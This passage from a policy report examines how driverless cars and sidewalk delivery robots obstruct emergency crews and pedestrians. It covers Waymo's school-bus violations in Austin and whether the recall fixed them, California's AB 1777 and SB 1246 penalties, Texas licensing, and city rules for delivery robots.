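If a city set the minimum passing distance at 18 inches, a Starship robot would need a path just over 60 inches wide to pass someone 20 inches wide, and about 66 inches wide to pass a 26-inch wheelchair. On a 48-inch path, the robot couldn't keep that distance from either. A rule that it must try to keep its distance doesn't specify whether it should squeeze past, stop or back up.

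For driverless cars, the report covers only curbside pickups and drop-offs. These should not block crosswalks, bike lanes or transit stops, and should take accessibility into account.

Innovation Factory's *Urban Robotics Foundation*, a page about the group behind much of this work, gave 2025 as the target for completing the series, but the work has taken longer. DIN's *Intelligent transport systems*, a project listing from Germany's standards body, dates the start of the second part, on operational concepts, to October 2025. According to an ISO project listing, the parts on how robots should behave on sidewalks, where they may go, and how they should signal to people were only proposals in May 2024.

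Cities Today reported proposed principles for sidewalk robot standards that would require robots to give way to humans and not harm or alarm people or animals. The rules would also have to consider how to keep a robot from getting stuck in a crowd for long. A robot that gives way by standing still could meet the first requirement but remain stuck in the crowd.

Bern Grush, whom the World Economic Forum identifies as the project's leader, has worked on sounds that a robot could use to say "excuse me" or "thank you". In Traffic Technology Today's *How R2D2 is inspiring sidewalk robot safety*, he was more worried about hijackers, and wanted robots to carry identifying marks and signals so that a monitoring system could spot one that shouldn't be there. The same signals could help a city trace a robot that blocks a ramp, but they wouldn't prove that its cargo was urgent.

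For cars, Tandon and colleagues describe a draft standard, IEEE P3474, that would use set scenarios and measurements to test whether a machine behaves as people expect. The scenarios could include a pedestrian waiting to cross or a dispute over who goes first.

The third part of ISO 4448, on how a robot should anticipate risks at a middle distance along its route, may be the most useful for a corner with no free space. ISO lists it as under development with a working draft, and a Serbian standards listing dates its current stage to May 4, 2026.

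## What happened after software fixes and new rules

The best-documented test of a fix for driverless cars comes from school buses in Austin, Texas. When a bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped, but in the fall of 2025 Waymo's cars kept driving past the buses. Waymo traced this fault, the opposite of blocking an ambulance, to a feature meant to keep its cars out of other vehicles' way.

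### Nineteen violations in thirteen weeks

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the cameras flag possible violations automatically, the contractor's staff discard the doubtful ones, and district police decide which deserve a citation. Unlike a fire department's reports, this count of violations doesn't depend on anyone deciding to complain, and the method stayed the same before and after the software fix.

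By November 20, 2025, Austin ISD had counted 19 violations by Waymo's cars since classes began in August, according to its letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). That is about 1.5 per week of school.

In its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why a car could stop for a school bus and then drive on. The cars already had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could wrongly treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and move it on to clear the road. A penalty for blocking others, like those proposed for curb ramps, can therefore do harm if the software misjudges what the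 car is blocking.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | First violation that Waymo later linked to the fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Atlanta |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| November 20 | Austin's count stands at 19, and the district asks Waymo to stop driving at school times |
| Early December | Waymo and the district test two cars with seven buses |
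| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
| March | Last month with a citation, according to Waymo |
| November 6 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

According to NHTSA, the Waymo in the Atlanta incident stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault.

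Waymo's December recall put on the public record a software update that the company had finished installing on November 17. The recall made no further changes to the cars. The district nevertheless listed the two separately when it complained of violations "even after the November software update and December software recall", and safety researcher Philip Koopman also counted them as separate failed fixes.

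### Did the fix work?

Between November 20 and mid-January, the district recorded five more violations. Excluding about three weeks of holidays, that is roughly one per school week, down from 1.5. Even if the update had made no difference, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer violations. The update didn't solve the problem in Austin, and the count is too small to show whether it helped a little.

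The district thought the failure was clear even earlier, because it had found five violations after Waymo said in a November 5 message that the updates were in place. But Waymo did not finish installing the software until November 17, so some of those cars may not have had it yet.

The joint test in December didn't end the violations either. Waymo's two cars spent four hours in a parking lot with buses from several manufacturers, and the district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told Ekbatani that there were "another two or three violations" afterward. Waymo said the session collected data on light patterns and conditions. This would help a car recognize a bus, but the fault in the recall report was that the car drove on after recognizing the bus and beginning to stop.

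The update may have corrected the fault Waymo described but left others. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the cars on video never visibly stopped or slowed, so they can't have stopped and then started again. Hafezizadeh also said that some didn't stop.

Another violation, in January, followed a remote agent's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street. The car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, but a better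 rule about yielding would not have corrected the agent's answer. Two days later, another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route.

### What federal investigators found a year later

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The query could lead to a demand for a new recall, but opening it doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

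Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the fix, but that doesn't mean violations became more frequent. The fault affected the fleet for about two months, while the period after the fix could be nearly a year, so even a much lower rate could produce more incidents. Investigators and companies also look harder for violations once they know about them. Outsiders can't calculate a rate because the agency has kept the total confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), Bot Mutiny's blog post on the filing.

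NHTSA must also be counting violations beyond those Austin's cameras recorded up to January. At most eight of the 24 violations there, a third, could have come after November 17. The other violations that make up NHTSA's majority after that date must have happened later, in other cities, or without a citation. Nobody cited Waymo for the September 22 violation, which the company found through its own monitoring.

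Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. If that is right, something has worked, because at a rate of even one violation a week in Austin alone, going without any for the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November would be practically impossible by luck. But the improvement came months after the November update, so a later change probably caused it. That could be new software, better instructions for remote agents, or routes that avoid buses, but Waymo doesn't say which in its statement.

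### Whether Waymo should have stopped driving at school times

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined. When it announced the recall, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations in January showed that the fixes were not sufficient.

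Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. The district's cameras now catch a little over 7,000 violations a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000. Koopman estimated that Waymo had 24 violations among its roughly 200 cars in Austin, a rate of 12%, compared with about 1% for human drivers. This exaggerates the difference, because robotaxis drive much more than private cars. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, or about 93 miles a day per car, while a typical American car covers about 30. Per mile, Waymo's rate is closer to four times the human rate. This estimate is rough, but it does not support defending Waymo on the basis of its better crash record.

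Koopman's strongest argument is that Waymo should be able to correct all of its cars after the first few violations, because they share software. District police said that about 98% of drivers who received a citation in the first semester didn't receive a second.

Waymo had options short of suspending the service for eight hours a day. Koopman suggested routing cars away from scheduled bus stops, or treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting off. The district publishes its stops and has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo took a similar interim step in June 2026, when it recalled 3,871 cars that might enter closed freeway construction zones. It changed the scope of their operations while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA (2026).

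### California's rules since July 2026

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, took effect on July 1, 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had adopted detailed regulations in April, which it summarized in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Three of the new requirements address problems from the San Francisco blackout or earlier cases.

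| Situation | What the rules require | What happened before |
|---|---|---|
| A first responder calls the company | A response within 30 seconds | A dispatcher in the blackout waited 53 minutes |
| Local emergency officials order a geofence | The company directs its cars out within two minutes and sends no more in | A Waymo was blocking Grant Avenue 11 minutes after the city's message |
| A car commits a moving violation | Police can send the company a notice of noncompliance | Officers had no driver to cite |

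The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its cars. The department's announcement gives no deadline for the last car to leave, and a car stuck in traffic or stopped in front of a fire engine may not be able to. A geofence also won't help a crew that meets a car outside the zone on the way to the emergency. Answering a call within 30 seconds helps only if the person who answers can move the car.

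Press coverage presented the notices as tickets. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026), for example, reported that police could now cite the manufacturer. The department's announcement mentions no fine, but the notices give the department a record of violations. It can respond by limiting a company's fleet size, operating area or speed, or the weather its cars drive in. For a company planning to expand fivefold, a cap on its fleet could cost far more than a traffic ticket.

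There is little evidence yet about whether the rules have worked. On July 4, three days after the law took effect, dozens of Waymo cars clogged streets in San Francisco, and several ran out of battery and needed towing, ABC7 San Francisco reported. Holiday crowds are a hard test, and three days is too short to judge a law. But the episode shows a gap in the law, because a car with a dead battery can't drive away in response to a geofence order.

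A week later, firefighter Mariano Elias told the station that fire engines had sometimes ended up "nose to nose" with a Waymo that detected the siren and stopped. The code on the cars that crews can scan to report a blockage worked only some of the time. Elias also said the fire department had 31 internal documents on incidents with driverless cars. This isn't evidence of improvement from the 55 reports in 2023, because Elias didn't say what period the documents cover. They may also be a different kind of record, since an officer writes them for a deputy chief.

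Mayor Daniel Lurie said there had been improvements over the last couple of years. The state's new reports on stranded cars will eventually provide better evidence, but companies only began filing them after the rules took effect, so there are no comparable figures from before. NHTSA also sent its letter about emergency scenes in the second week of July, so if blockages fall, it will be hard to tell how much of the drop came from the state's rules, from federal pressure or from software improvements Waymo would have made anyway. A comparison with cities in other states could help isolate the effect of the state's rules, if those cities record blockages the same way.

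### The 30-minute penalty

A separate law, SB 1246, will fine robotaxi companies if their cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on July 1, 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

A company can be fined up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an ambulance, fire truck or police for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician (SFCTA, *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Other violations carry fines of up to $5,000. City attorneys and county counsels can sue to collect the fines, and the money goes to the city or county that brings the case.

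Few of the known blockages would qualify under the 30-minute limit, though a patient in cardiac arrest can die long before then. An officer drove the Waymo off Nueces Street in Austin within two minutes of arriving. During the San Francisco blackout, city staff first called at 5:28 p.m. about the car blocking an ambulance. They were still asking for a team 27 minutes later, so that car might have reached the limit. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, cites a car stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, so even this case is borderline.

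The fine is also modest. People had to retrieve or move 64 cars after the blackout. Even if every one had blocked a crew long enough to be fined, Waymo would have owed at most $640,000 under the 30-minute provision.

Other parts of the law may matter more. A company will have to send a technician immediately when a first responder asks for one. If a failure affects many cars, the company will have to tell local dispatchers where the cars are and what condition they are in. It will also need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could run at once. This addresses the queue that formed in San Francisco, but network capacity won't shorten a queue if there aren't enough people to answer.

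### How lawmakers weakened the bill

Cortese's original bill was much stricter. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an April analysis, describes a version that required a technician on the scene within 10 minutes and one remote worker for every three passenger cars. That version would also have fined companies $10,000 for any obstruction that interfered with an emergency, with no 30-minute wait.

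That version would also have protected some disabled pedestrians. A company would have had to clear a car from a crosswalk, or from a space or ramp designated for disabled people, within five minutes if the car could drive and 30 minutes if it needed towing. Cars carrying a disabled passenger would have been exempt. The official summary of the enacted law lists no such deadline. The law's largest fine now covers only blocked emergency crews, so it does little for a wheelchair user stuck behind a robotaxi.

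Lawmakers softened the staffing rules in stages. An amendment described in the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* replaced the 10-minute arrival rule with a 20-minute limit to be met in at least 90% of cases, and changed the ratio to one remote worker for every five cars. The final law requires the Department of Motor Vehicles to publish guidelines on reasonable response times by July 2028, and its summary includes no ratio or arrival time.

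The original bill would also have required all remote staff to be in the United States, but the final requirement covers only remote drivers. Waymo says its remote agents advise the cars but don't drive them, so it could apparently keep using agents in the Philippines.

### Objections about cost and conflicting rules

The staffing ratio would have been expensive. For every 1,000 cars on the road, a company would have needed about 333 remote workers on duty under the first version and 200 under the second, compared with about 23 at the ratio Waymo reported in February 2026. Most of the additional workers would have had nothing to do on a normal day. A limit on how long a car may wait for an answer, including during a surge, would address the harm more directly, and companies could meet it by making cars that need less help.

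The companies' best example against the 10-minute rule was a stretch of Interstate 40 with more than 60 miles between exits, where no technician could reliably reach a car in 10 minutes. The companies also cited the average Los Angeles commute of nearly 32 minutes. That example is less convincing because a company can station technicians around a city in advance, as ambulance services do. Varying the deadline by type of area would have resolved the first objection while keeping a deadline in cities.

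Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), a comment from a free-market think tank, argued that the bill imposed rigid rules and would restart a process that had already taken two years. The complaint about timing has some merit, since lawmakers were rewriting the requirements before AB 1777 had taken effect. But AB 1777 left a gap. Conklin's *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026), written for an association of California cities, noted that companies had no duty to provide help on the scene when their cars caused an obstruction.

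The bill's sponsor, the labor union SEIU California, could gain members from the staffing requirements. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) questioned a provision requiring any contractor that supplies technicians to employ at least 50 of them. The committee observed that this could create jobs but might also stop a company from using a small towing firm that was closer. It also warned that a broad definition of a fleetwide emergency could flood dispatchers with notices about minor faults.

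Companies also objected that enforcement by local attorneys would create a patchwork across the state. That objection is weaker against SB 1246 than against separate city rules, because every local attorney would enforce the same state law. The committee said city attorneys could already sue passenger carriers over violations. Some inconsistency is still likely, since one city may sue over an incident that another ignores.

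Rules could conflict more seriously if cities wrote their own. In July 2026, San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan proposed a fee for cars that impede an emergency response or cause a false emergency report. The city attorney was drafting the legislation, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect before the end of the year. Chan described the fee as cost recovery, which would limit what the city could charge, though headlines called it a fine. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, the two hours and 36 minutes that dispatchers spent on calls to Waymo during the blackout would come to $520. Charging for delayed fire crews' time would raise the total, but probably not by enough to change how a company designs its cars.

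The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would override state and local rules on driverless cars. Companies could plan for one set of requirements instead of many differing rules, but the change could also remove protections. Firefighters would want the national requirements to include a fast answer from companies and a working geofence.

### Texas and the federal response

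Texas doesn't let its cities regulate driverless cars, but the state has begun to supervise the cars itself. New state rules require companies to obtain a license and have an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The state can withdraw a license. An emergency response plan is less useful unless somebody tests it. Austin already had an understanding with the companies about exclusion zones, but Waymo's zone was too small on the night of the March shooting.

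A fair test in Austin would compare the number of blockages per emergency call near a driverless car before and after the rules took effect. The city's dashboard doesn't provide the data for this comparison, but the school district's cameras come much closer.

In a July letter, NHTSA asked developers to present solutions for emergency scenes by the end of that month. The inquiry it opened into Waymo in November concerned school buses, so it didn't directly test what the company had done about fire engines. Also in November, four months after the letter and California's new rules, a video showed a similar failure when a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. One video can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the software still didn't reliably recognize a common police maneuver. Under the new rules, officers could at least send Waymo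 a notice if the car broke a traffic law.

### Delivery robots

Cities have mostly dealt with delivery robots through permits and bans. Toronto's 2021 ban prevents robots from blocking its sidewalks, but it also ends any benefit to people who find it hard to leave home. Under Chicago's pilot, robots could still block sidewalks and could still help those people until May 2027, when the city council must decide whether to continue the program. The injury reports the council will have from the companies don't cover blockages.

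Delivery robot companies have announced several fixes. Starship changed its robots' waiting points in Pittsburgh in 2019 and later trained the robots to recognize wheelchairs. Serve promised improvements after the collision in West Hollywood, and Coco corrected the routing that had filled a Chicago sidewalk with robots. None of these announcements included counts of blocked pedestrians before and after the changes.

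Chicago could get better evidence before its pilot ends. Suppose robots now block 10% of the wheelchair users they meet at a set of narrow corners, and a company says a software update has cut this to 2%. If the city staged about 140 encounters with each version, it would have roughly a four-in-five chance of confirming a drop that large. At five minutes per encounter, testing each version would take under 12 hours. The city could make the test a condition of renewing the permits and pay wheelchair users to run it.

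Disability law might eventually force changes too, and Serve has acknowledged that risk to investors. But in October 2025 the federal guidelines were still not binding on ordinary city sidewalks, so a wheelchair user who sued over a blocked path might not be able to rely on the guidelines' minimum clear width of 48 inches. A city can require that width in its own robot permits without waiting for federal action, and ban robots from any sidewalk where a stopped one would leave less space.
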